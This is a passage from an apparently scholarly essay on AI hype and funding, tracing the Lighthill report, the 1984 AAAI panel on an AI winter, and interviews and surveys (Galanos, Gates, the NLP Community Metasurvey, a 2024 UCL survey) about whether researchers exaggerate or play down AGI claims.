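The best-known attack on AI in Britain came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who had no AI funding to defend. The Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university science, had helped set up a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh under Donald Michie in the 1960s. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts that by the early 1970s the council worried that the field wasn't delivering what it had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked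 Lighthill to look at the field as an outsider.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave what he called a highly personal view of the field after two months of reading and asking around. He charged £491.40 for 39 days of work. He sorted the field into three kinds of work. He thought two of them, advanced automation (such as machines that read printed characters) and computer models of the brain, had a clear purpose and some success. The third, building general-purpose robots, was supposed to connect the other two, but he found little progress in it and no good argument for continuing.

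One of his technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 10 options at each of 10 steps has 10 billion sequences to search, and each further step multiplies that number by 10. He argued that methods that worked on a tabletop with a few coloured blocks would therefore fail in a factory. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that researchers had known about the problem from the beginning.

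Lighthill also judged that discoveries had not produced "the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field. He added that the published predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that those researchers were embarrassed when the predictions failed. This is a rare early report of a gap between what people in AI said in public and what they thought. But Lighthill didn't say which researchers had told him this, and anyone writing to a reviewer for the funding council had a motive to sound sober.

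In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's and Michie's papers to examine why the report reached its conclusions. He argues that the council had guided Lighthill in advance, so the report was less independent than it looked. He also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once held back a paper on noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for the designers of aircraft engines.

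The second argument weakens the suspicion that Lighthill simply wrote what his client wanted, since he had held the underlying principle for decades. But the council could choose whom to ask, and a funder who wants a sceptical report can get one without bribery by appointing a respected scientist who is already sceptical. Readers couldn't detect such a selection effect from the published report alone. One later British commentator defended the appointment in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, calling Lighthill "very much an inside-outsider".

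The council printed the report together with several responses. Michie defended his department and asked for more money for computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had left a chair in theoretical chemistry to join the same department, took Lighthill's side. In his response he coined the term "cognitive science" for the kind of AI he valued, which tried to explain the mind. His position was more comfortable than Michie's, because he had held a Royal Society research professorship since 1968 and Lighthill had praised work like his. He also had reasons other than money to side with Lighthill. He had long held that view of AI, and by then he and Michie were on bad terms over administration and access to the department's computers.

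Lighthill's complaint about usefulness was odd in Michie's case because, as Agar notes, Michie had helped launch a university company to sell software from his own department. In an earlier study for the council, Michie had also drawn much the same map of the field as Lighthill, with a question mark on the bridge in the middle.

Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell. The web page *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, though research continued, with no further attempt at a major programme until September 1982. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By then AI had produced more useful programs, and the Japanese government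 had announced a big computing project that alarmed its competitors. Because the evidence and the funding climate improved together, we can't tell which of them led to Needham's change of emphasis, if it was one.

Overclaiming certainly contributed to the Lighthill episode, but so did the price of American computers, a feud in one department and Lighthill's firm opinions about applied science. People often describe the episode simply as a punishment for overclaiming.

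### Escalating promises and the panel of 1984

The clearest description of how grants can inflate promises comes from the United States in the same period. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who trained at Stanford in the 1970s, told the writer Daniel Crevier that his colleagues were caught in a "web of increasing exaggeration". Their results fell well short of what they had promised DARPA, but they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Eventually, Moravec said, some people at DARPA decided to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

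Moravec was describing other people's motives, years later. Congress had also told DARPA in 1969 to fund research with a direct military purpose, so open-ended AI research would probably have lost funding even if its proposals had made only modest promises.

By 1984, funding for AI had recovered. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed to build self-driving vehicles, Japan was funding its "fifth generation" of computers, and companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1985 corporations spent over a billion dollars on AI. At its 1984 conference, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the boom could last, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

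Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the vehicles fail, the Japanese give up, the start-ups go under, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He said some people already called this the AI winter. He thought it was unlikely, but he wanted the field to prevent it by disciplining itself and educating the public.

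Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun and that he could probably solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He gave enthusiasm as his motive. He may have had others he didn't mention, but a young scientist who loves a problem and underestimates it can overpromise even without the incentive of DARPA funding.

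Schank did not think newspapers mattered much. He was afraid of big companies whose AI groups were staffed by people who had read one book about it. He predicted that when those groups failed, the companies' presidents would complain to people near the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose interest in AI too. Schank, who had started companies himself, told the audience that start-ups founded by AI researchers did not present the same problem.

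Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected failures and a shake-out but thought that government money would continue and probably grow. When someone asked about DARPA's earlier speech-understanding programme, which had ended in the 1970s with a severe cut, Ohlander, who hadn't been there at the time, said he had heard that the agency sacrificed it to newer projects. He saw no chance of the same thing happening again.

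John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment leads people to withdraw money. He argued that a customer who expects a perfect program and gets a useful one learns something about the technology and carries on. He had built the best-known success of the time, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. When an audience member asked for other successes, he named several but said he didn't know how much money they saved.

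The speakers' forecasts fit their jobs fairly closely, except for that of B. Chandrasekaran, who introduced himself as one of the few academics not in business and forecast an "AI dusk". The speaker from DARPA trusted DARPA, the builder of a successful program trusted the customers, and the founder of start-ups blamed large companies. Their jobs also gave them different knowledge. Someone who deals with satisfied customers every week has more reason than a professor to praise customers, but also has better evidence about them.

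Three years later the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and in 1988 the Strategic Computing programme cancelled new spending on AI. Drew McDermott's worst case had been more accurate than he thought, though the causes were partly different from those the panel had discussed. By then, ordinary workstations could run the same software for less money, which would have ruined the makers of specialised machines even if every expert system had worked as advertised.

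### Avoiding the name

The renaming that Drew McDermott imagined had already begun when he spoke. A man from a large company told the panel that his firm had an AI group of four people who didn't claim to do AI. They had replaced the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems", and he said, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI'." He called this expectation management. His account is first-hand evidence that people changed their public wording because they feared the consequences of overclaiming, but it comes from one man in a company, who was talking about customers and managers rather than grants.

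Another member of the audience advised younger people to call themselves computer scientists if the money ran out, and mathematicians if that failed. In Britain, the programme that revived government funding in the 1980s used the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The phrase describes what those programs were, so its use doesn't prove that anyone was disguising AI research. The same applies to "machine learning" and the other names that spread in the 1990s, since a researcher who dropped the word "AI" may have been hiding an ambition or may never have had it.

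In 2005, John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers.

Nils Nilsson objected to the narrowing of the field's goals as well as its language. He had worked in SRI's group when it gave up neural networks for symbolic AI, and in May 1973 he and ten other American researchers had written to Flowers about the Lighthill report. In his 1995 essay "Eye on the Prize", he argued that the field had begun with programs meant to be general problem solvers and had moved to "performance programs", each competent in one narrow area. He thought the field was beginning to return to general competence. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), he proposed measuring progress by how many paid human jobs a machine could do. He wanted researchers to build one system that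 could learn those jobs, instead of automating them one at a time.

Nilsson made the charge most plainly in his later history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that concern for respectability had had a stultifying effect on some researchers, who had retreated to building aids for human thought. This comes close to accusing them of preference falsification, but he was reporting an impression and did not count how many colleagues it applied to. Some had surely concluded that general intelligence was too hard to be worth attempting yet, a scientific opinion they could have reached without fearing for their reputations. Nilsson was an emeritus professor by 2005 and risked little by saying such things. He also belonged to a generation that had joined the field when general intelligence was its stated aim.

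Most of the people who took up the term "AGI" worked outside the main university departments. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, where few AI researchers would have seen it. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a collection of essays, and the book appeared in 2007. The first AGI conference was held in Memphis in 2008. Legg once worked at a start-up that Goertzel ran, and later co-founded DeepMind.

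They needed a new term because "AI" had come to mean narrow programs. They also risked less by using one that respectable colleagues found embarrassing, since they depended less on those colleagues' approval. As with Lighthill, the record fits both an incentive effect, in which people with less to lose spoke more boldly, and a selection effect, in which people who wanted to pursue general intelligence left departments that had given it up or never joined them.

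### Why caution looked cheap

Researchers concluded from this history that someone who promises too much can lose the whole field its funding, while someone who is too cautious loses little. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) still gives a version of this lesson to language technology researchers who talk to journalists. He argues that realistic expectations have modest drawbacks for the field compared with a sudden collapse of public interest, but concedes that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees the field.

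An invented example shows why that concession matters. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and one of them can win a grant worth 10 units by promising too much. Her promise makes a collapse slightly more likely, with an average loss to the field of 50 units. If everyone bears an equal share, she gains 10 units and loses 0.05, while her colleagues lose 49.95 between them. People in her position will therefore overclaim, despite the fear of another winter, unless their colleagues punish them for it with bad reviews or ridicule. In this example, the punishment would have to outweigh her net gain of 9.95 units to deter her.

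Colleagues who punish overclaims can't always tell an exaggeration from an unusual but honest forecast, so they will sometimes silence honest forecasters too. The field has no similar check on excessive caution. Minsky and Papert's guess about extra layers doesn't seem to have hurt either man much, but researchers who wanted to work on neural networks had trouble finding major funding through the 1970s and early 1980s.

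This gives academics who remember the 1980s a stronger motive to play down AGI than it gives someone who entered the field in 2015. Not all of them act on it. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks through years when funding was scarce and now warns about powerful AI as forcefully as anyone.

### Whether the winters happened

Some historians doubt the history this lesson depends on. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, examined the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, and concluded that the first AI winter had not happened. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

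Joining a society costs little and reflects interest in the field, so his membership figures don't show that grant funding was maintained. A few large laboratories could still have suffered severe cuts. But journalists and historians later interviewed the people who ran those laboratories, and the resulting accounts could easily have mistaken their bad decade for a decline in AI as a whole.

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the "AI winter" metaphor. He argues that AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept developing while confidence and funding were low, since otherwise there would have been nothing to revive. The metaphor also suggests that winters must recur, which nobody has shown. In his history, investors and governments mostly wanted industrial and military applications and cared little about artificial brains. Under that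 pressure, and after some researchers had exaggerated what they could do soon, AI slowly changed from a science of thinking machines into a practical technology. Personal rivalries, politics and international competition also contributed.

On this account, hype moves from one social group to another rather than fading and then coming back, sometimes because researchers rename old techniques and sometimes because people outside the field take an interest in the field. Galanos found that in the 2010s prominent people with no technical background in AI did much to spread both the utopian and the catastrophic predictions, while few specialists took part in the public debate. In the 1984 transcript, which also fits this pattern, professors worried about expectations that companies had picked up from them.

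The theory that hype moves from one group to another is hard to test because some group is always excited about something. A historian who looks hard enough will find one that fits, so the theory can't be disproved without an independent measure of hype. It is still a useful warning against treating "the field" as if all its researchers were saying the same thing, since the ones talking when newspapers are full of AGI may not be the ones whose grants are at stake.

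The causes of the 1980s winter are also more complicated than the lesson implies. Wilson summarises an analysis by the AI researcher James Hendler, who named three. American government funding had fallen in the 1970s, and the damage showed five to ten years later, once existing projects had run out. AI researchers had disowned expert systems, although industry was using them successfully. And hardware had become so cheap that the big laboratories lost their advantage. Broken promises may explain the funding cuts, but disowning expert systems looks like the opposite of overclaiming, since researchers gave up credit for something that worked.

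### Histories by interested witnesses

Much of what people know about these episodes comes from those who took part. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982) is a history of the field by one of the founders of symbolic AI. This doesn't make the history wrong, but Newell was on the winning side of the perceptron controversy and wrote it a few years before neural networks came back, with sponsorship from DARPA, which had backed his side.

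Lighthill and Michie continued to disagree about Lighthill's report into the 1980s. Michie complained that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult enough experts. Lighthill wrote to the research council's new head in November 1982 that the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with Michie moved to the sidelines. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. The BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in 1973, and the recording is publicly available because, according to AIAI's *BBC TV*, Michie wanted it released.

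Letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than later memories because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. They can establish who asked for what, in which order, and what reasons people gave, but not what people would have decided under different funding. Flowers wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, ten months before the report, and the council's guidance is on record, but no letter can show what Lighthill would have written for a council that wanted to buy the computers.

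## Interviews with researchers about grants, promises and hype

Sociologists can ask working researchers what they put in their grant applications and why. AI researchers talk fairly freely about exaggerating the practical benefits of their work, but they have said almost nothing about whether money affects what they say about AGI, partly because interviewers have rarely asked.

### What AI specialists in Britain admitted

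Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK for the doctoral thesis that contains his history of AI. He did so between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT made AGI an everyday topic. Nineteen of the specialists belonged to one AI and robotics centre, a collaboration between two universities. Nine of the 25 were professors, and 16 had strong connections to industry. He asked how they defined AI, how they dealt with funders, and what they thought of the field's past and present promises. He gave them comic pseudonyms that hint at their specialities. Lloyd Fluidic, for example, works on fluid robotics.

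The interviewees said that hype could harm their research because people would expect or fear more than it could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, though Galanos doesn't give a number. He reports that the people he left out of his chapter on promises, most of them younger, all agreed that certain promises were necessary to get a grant. Those promises were not necessarily exaggerated.

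Some of the admissions were mild. Douglas Medicliff, who uses neural networks in medicine, felt some pressure to overemphasise likely outcomes because applicants have to excite reviewers. Otto Sensious, who works on computer vision for driverless vehicles, said he had to be "kind of bullish" about what his research might achieve. Fluidic went further, saying that his group told funders it would do one thing, took the money and did something else. He believed that many people doing good science worked this way. Misdescribing plans is a different offence from exaggeration, since a researcher can do it while promising modest results.

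Researchers also renamed their work to suit funders, which didn't require them to change their minds about what machines could do. Maurice Constructeur, a construction engineer, said that reviewers would now reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it didn't offer them AI. Theodore Prover remembered the opposite problem in the 1980s, when British funding for AI came under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". People in AI hated the name, he said, "but we still took the money".

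Dalia Virtualia described a psychologist she worked with who wanted to use a small desktop robot with schoolchildren, including children with autism. His colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it didn't yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers wouldn't let the project through without it. Virtualia said the reviewers were social scientists who didn't know what the technology could do. The story is second-hand, but the pressure it describes is plausible, because reviewers from another field can't easily tell an ambitious promise from an impossible one. An applicant therefore has more to gain by exaggerating to them than to specialists.

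### Two funders and two kinds of proposal

Connie Converse, a professor who works on conversational AI, said that if she oversells a proposal, reviewers for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, object that it's "a bit much". She said applicants have to start from a concrete problem and show a plausible way of tackling it, and that reviewers love to see a formula. She named one hard problem in AI, which Galanos keeps confidential, and said that promising to solve it would be lying.

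The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, wanted vision instead. Converse found it hard to be both visionary and realistic, and she had never won one of its grants.

If she is right, grants reward hype only in some cases, and the same researcher has a reason to be cautious in one application and bold in the next, even if their views have not changed.

A study could easily miss this if it pooled results from different funders. Suppose, for example, that a cautious funder accepts 20% of modest proposals and 10% of bold ones, while a visionary funder accepts 5% of modest proposals and 15% of bold ones. If both funders receive the same number of each kind, 12.5% of modest proposals and 12.5% of bold ones succeed overall. Someone looking only at the pooled results would conclude that boldness made no difference, although it halved an applicant's chances with one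 funder and tripled them with the other. Studies that count promotional words in large collections of grant applications have this problem whenever they mix funders.

Converse is only one interviewee, though, and because she has never won an ERC grant, she may prefer to think that the ERC wants a kind of writing she can't do. Others saw European funding differently. Virtualia complained that the EU had become risk-averse and keen on industry, and that funders follow fashion. Shengin Eering, who had moved from industry to a university, got more of his funding from Europe than from EPSRC and said he would go wherever the money was. Galanos treats these as conflicting views of the ERC, but both interviewees were talking about European funding in general, of which the ERC is only one source.

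Sensious's bullishness is harder to reconcile with Converse's account, because both were describing a British research council. The difference may be that Converse was talking about an application's method, which a specialist can check, while Sensious was talking about its benefits to society, which nobody can check in advance. A colleague who had evaluated such schemes told Galanos that EPSRC had accepted researchers' belief that their work was useful in place of evidence, whereas the Economic and Social Research Council had been much stricter. An EPSRC application could therefore describe its method soberly and still exaggerate its benefits.

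It also matters whether anyone checks the promise afterwards. Fluidic said that British grants arrived as a block, with no checkpoints. Virtualia remembered British funders assessing final reports until they ran out of people to do it. Her European projects had review meetings. Constructeur got most of his money from other sources, including a construction body that behaved like a customer and might offer more money if it liked the work.

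In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters paid for accuracy stay closer to the consensus than those paid for publicity. Researchers have a reason to be accurate with a customer who may not return, but not with a funding council that never reads the final report. An applicant who gets an exaggeration past the reviewers therefore has little more to fear from that council.

### Impact statements outside AI

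The statement of benefits that Sensious had to write is called an impact statement. It is the part of a grant application where researchers describe how their work will benefit society or the economy. For her doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, Jenn Chubb studied academics' attitudes to this sort of requirement by interviewing 51 mid- or late-career academics in the UK and Australia. *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact* (Reed and Chubb, 2018) dates the interviews to between 2011 and 2013.

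*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on 50 of the interviews. Academics told Chubb that they embellished their impact statements, and the article treats this as a threat to scholarly integrity that comes from competition for grants. Chubb and Watermeyer call the habit "impact sensationalism", which is also the title of a post they wrote about it.

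The University of York (2016) noted in its summary that applicants had to specify the impact of their research in advance. Some of what they called embellishment may therefore have been guesswork that the form required them to present as a plan. A chemist who writes that her new material could lead to better batteries isn't lying if she privately puts the chance at one in a hundred, but she has left out the number. Researchers can likewise say in public that AGI "could" arrive within ten years without saying how likely they think that is.

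The timing of the interviews probably made the problem look worse. Demands for evidence of impact were fairly new, and many academics feared that they would squeeze out research with no foreseeable use. *The politics of research impact*, a related paper that also draws on 51 interviews, describes the early debate as dominated by resistance. Academics who opposed the requirement had a motive to say that it forced people to make things up.

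These interviews were about academics in general, and about documents that few people read. Experienced reviewers know that applicants exaggerate and may discount their claims. Newspaper readers have less practice at this, so the same exaggeration could mislead them more. But colleagues may also read what a researcher says in a newspaper, which may make some researchers more careful in interviews than in applications. Chubb's evidence cannot show which of these effects matters more.

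### Deadlines, news coverage and hype

For a larger and more recent study, *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about how they write and communicate, and identified three difficulties: dealing with hype, explaining technical knowledge and keeping up with the pressure to publish. According to the University of Notre Dame, whose technology ethics lab funded the work, John Gallagher carried out the interviews over two years, mostly with people who had doctorates and who taught and researched AI at universities.

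The university's summary attributes hype mostly to people other than scholars. In its account, news coverage inflates both hopes and fears, films such as *The Terminator* mislead the public, and scholars have to deal with the resulting misconceptions. Galanos's interviewees complained about the media too, but many also described their own contribution to the hype. The subject of the interviews may explain the difference, since Galanos asked about funders and promises, while Gallagher was studying communication. IBM also sponsors Notre Dame's lab and committed $20 million to it over ten years. A company that sells AI benefits if people blame journalists and Hollywood for the hype, but that isn't evidence that IBM influenced the findings.

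The interviewees were more critical of their own field when they discussed publishing. They described moving from one big conference deadline to the next and producing more papers, faster, with less polish and more mistakes. Preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review, added to the rush. The reported complaint is about errors and lack of rigour, which haste can cause even when nobody wants to impress a funder. It is not about overstated results, although an author in a hurry might well overstate one.

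Gallagher and colleagues also list video production and social media activity among these researchers' writing practices, which fits Weissburg and colleagues' evidence that papers shared by influencers receive more citations. Together, these findings suggest that getting noticed is now part of the job, though researchers can use videos to correct hype as easily as to spread it.

### What interviewees said about AGI

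Galanos asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings, but he didn't mention AGI in any of the questions on his list. Some interviewees brought up human-level or superhuman machines themselves. Virtualia doubted that people who talk about superintelligence know what they mean by it. She wanted to build useful things without "visions of robots taking over the world", and thought even a robot that could help around the house was a long way off.

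Her reasons were that she regarded intelligence as a social label rather than a scientific one and knew how hard domestic robots were to build. In the passages that Galanos quotes, she doesn't connect her doubts to her funding or her colleagues' opinions. Shyness probably doesn't explain this, since she complained freely about funders in the same interview, but she could have been influenced without noticing.

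Two older researchers offered explanations for the bold predictions of AI's founders. Isaac Cognispatious, who was a visiting fellow at Edinburgh in the year of the Lighthill report, thought the founders had spoken out of excitement, not dishonesty. Predictions in their grant applications failed because the problems were harder than anyone had realised. Aaron Auticous argued that many of the founders' claims weren't really predictions. He called them "motivational statements", meant to make the speaker and the audience want to take part, and said they lose their effect if the speaker qualifies them. He suspected that some deep learning researchers were now making such statements, and that politicians would take them literally.

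Auticous's idea could explain how someone might announce human-level AI without quite forecasting it. For example, a researcher who wants to recruit students might say "we will build it by 2030" where a forecaster would say "there is a 15% chance". But Auticous was interpreting what other people had said, not admitting to having done this himself.

John McCarthy came closest to a personal admission in the BBC's 1973 television debate, which Galanos quotes. When Lighthill asked why the field shouldn't simply be called computer science, McCarthy replied, to laughter from the audience, that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study.

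McCarthy went on to explain that he and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the title "automata studies", because Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" too flashy. Hardly any of the papers they received had to do with McCarthy's goal, so he decided to stop flying "false flags" and say openly that the long-term aim was human-level intelligence. By his account, the cautious name had been misleading. His remark sounds like a confession that he chose a grand name to attract funds, but it is hard to classify this as an incentive effect, because the money gave him an occasion to say what he already wanted.

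In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about AGI, 92 of them selected from submissions to two leading conferences. Sixty-six worked only in academia, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students. Gates described very capable systems, perhaps able to replace people in all current jobs, and asked whether such systems would ever exist and, if so, when.

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that such systems would exist. Of these, 32% expected them within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range (some people gave more than one answer). Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, including several who also said that it would. We can't tell from a category as broad as "within 50 years" how many would have made a near-term AGI claim. The answers also came before ChatGPT and the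 much stronger systems that followed it.

Interviewees who thought AGI would never happen most often said they couldn't see it coming out of current progress. The published analysis doesn't list career, funding or respectability among the common reasons for people's views. Incentives did come up when Gates asked 55 people whether they might work on AI alignment, research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or have a specific question to work on or some incentive. But these answers were about what to study, and a researcher can avoid a subject for lack of funding while still saying exactly what she thinks about it.

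Gates wasn't looking for hidden motives. An early version of the interview asked what motivated people in their work, but Gates dropped the question, and only 22 people answered it.

Two patterns in the answers might be relevant to the influence of reputation or employment. Researchers who expected AGI sooner seemed to have a higher h-index, which rises as a researcher publishes more papers that others cite. Age made little difference. Groups that expected AGI later also included a somewhat larger share of academics, except for the group that said AGI would never happen.

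Well-cited researchers could have been speaking more freely, since a strong reputation might protect them when they say things their colleagues find odd. They might equally have known more, or worked in the fastest-moving parts of the field. The analysis describes the pattern for academics as rough and noisy, and because it compares answers by field, employer, age and citations, a few apparent patterns could easily have arisen by chance.

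### What people will say in confidence

Anonymity clearly helped Galanos get candid answers. Before giving him one important piece of information, an interviewee pointed at the recorder and said this would be for the anonymous part. Fluidic would be very unlikely to tell a funder what he told Galanos about spending its money.

However, some admissions are easier to make than others. Academics often complain about grant applications, and someone who says that everybody exaggerates on the forms comes across as worldly. It would be more embarrassing for a professor to say that he plays down AGI to keep his colleagues' respect, or for a company researcher to say that she plays it up because of her shares. People who readily admit to some exaggeration may still keep quiet about these motives, even when promised anonymity.

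Many of the harshest remarks were about other people. Wolfgang Swarmroboter said that many researchers he knew with well-paid projects weren't the most successful but knew how to write proposals. Ravi Autonomaskar thought many groups were arrogant in their promises. Fluidic claimed that nobody works on these projects for the good of society and that everyone on them wants to become a professor at a top university. All three worked in a field where researchers compete for the same money, and none could observe anyone else's motives. Fluidic's remarks about his own group are better evidence, because he was there and they don't flatter him.

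Interviewees can also be wrong about their own motives. A researcher who loses a grant may find it easier to believe that she was too honest than that her idea was weak. One who wins may later describe genuine enthusiasm as strategy. Interviewers hear the explanation that makes sense to the speaker afterwards, and Chubb's interviewees were explaining their response to a policy that many of them disliked.

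The samples and methods add further problems. Galanos invited another 25 people, but one declined and 24 never replied. Perhaps those with a grievance were keener to talk. He let interviewees correct their transcripts, which made their opinions more exact but also allowed them to tone things down. He found the conversations too varied for strict coding, so he chose quotations to illustrate themes, and these don't show how common each view was. Gates reports numbers, but sometimes decided whether to ask a question based on how interested the person seemed. One person assigned most of the labels behind those numbers, without a systematic second check.

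Asking researchers directly would help, but their answers might not be true. If an interviewer asked 97 randomly chosen researchers whether money or colleagues had ever changed what they said about AGI, and all of them said no, she could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the field would say yes if asked. But she still wouldn't know how many of the 97 were mistaken or lying.

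## Surveys of what researchers believe and what they think others believe

Someone answering a survey usually has less to gain or lose than someone talking to a reporter, because survey teams publish totals without names. Survey answers can therefore indicate private opinion, which can be compared with public statements. If the professors quoted in newspapers mostly dismissed AGI while most professors surveyed said it was close, that would suggest preference falsification. If the public statements and survey answers roughly agreed, it would be harder to claim that many professors were pretending.

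These surveys are a rough benchmark. A researcher who has talked herself into a convenient opinion will give that opinion anonymously too, and most people invited to take one of the surveys don't respond.

### Guessing what colleagues think

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about controversies in their field. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, and is named for its meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict how others would answer.

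Respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they would rather not say. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly, picking one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using each band's midpoint, so 40–60% counted as 50%. They analysed the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

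They wanted to find mistaken beliefs about the field because such beliefs can change what people do. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she considers important if she thinks, perhaps wrongly, that her colleagues don't value it.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. One statement was that existing techniques, with all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did.

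On AGI itself, 58% agreed that understanding its possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. The average guesses were close to both figures. So the field misjudged its own opinion of scaling but seemed to know that it was divided over AGI. (Neither statement is a near-term AGI claim. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 could have agreed with both.)

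The contrast is weaker than it looks, though. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will probably pick the middle band, which counts as 50%. If every respondent had done this, they would have appeared well informed about AGI, where the true figures were 57% and 58%, and badly misinformed about scaling, where it was 17%. Michael and colleagues mention this tendency to pick the middle as a possible explanation for some of the errors. Respondents did know something, since they guessed that 65% would say the field focused too much on benchmark scores, and 88% did. But their guess about scaling was close to the 50% expected from people who had no idea.

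Such ignorance is one of the conditions for preference falsification in Kuran's theory. In 2022, those who doubted scaling outnumbered those who believed in it by nearly five to one, but they apparently didn't know it. If anyone kept quiet for fear of being in the minority, it was more likely a sceptic than a believer. Similarly, two-thirds of respondents agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because the critics don't often say so in public.

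Michael and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of AGI and told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should. Even so, fewer than 20% of respondents declined to take a side on any statement in the survey. This might suggest that few researchers think AGI is too ill-defined to discuss, although those who do could instead have disagreed that AGI should be a priority.

Many respondents also expected another AI winter. Of those who took a side, 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half within ten years, and 62% expected it within thirty. Researchers who expect such a decline have a reason to worry about colleagues who promise too much.

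The sample overrepresented Americans, who were 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main society. It also leaned towards Twitter users, as 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there. More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. Those who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and those who were slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5.

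Michael and colleagues think even these anonymous answers fall somewhere between "objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to side with a familiar camp. A respondent tired of hearing about scaling, for example, might disagree with a statement about it more firmly than she would if she had to bet on the answer. This is a reason for caution with all the surveys here, but it affects the comparison between guesses and answers less, because respondents were guessing how their colleagues would answer the same statements.

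### Does the employer make a difference?

In the same 2022 survey, majorities in both academia (82%) and industry (58%) thought that private firms had too much influence over the field. Incentives would explain the gap, since people are usually reluctant to criticise their employers. Selection would explain it equally well, because researchers who resent the power of companies are less likely to join one.

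Michael and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between working in industry and thinking that firms have too much influence, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. This was one of the strongest links between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions. The ten strongest correlations they list, which go down to 0.19, include none between employer and either statement about AGI. A correlation just below 0.19 could still mean a gap of roughly 20 percentage points, so respondents in companies and universities may have differed moderately over AGI. But employer was a weak predictor of any individual's opinion. Respondents' other beliefs, such as whether language models could understand language, were better predictors.

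O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, but didn't publish this analysis until March 2026. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

Of these respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Like Michael and colleagues, the UCL team gave no definition of AGI. They also gave no date, and "inevitable" is an odd word to use in a survey of scientists. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely by 2040 might disagree because a war or a ban could prevent it, while someone who expects it in 300 years could agree. The result does show that a professor who publicly takes AGI seriously shares that view with many of those who replied.

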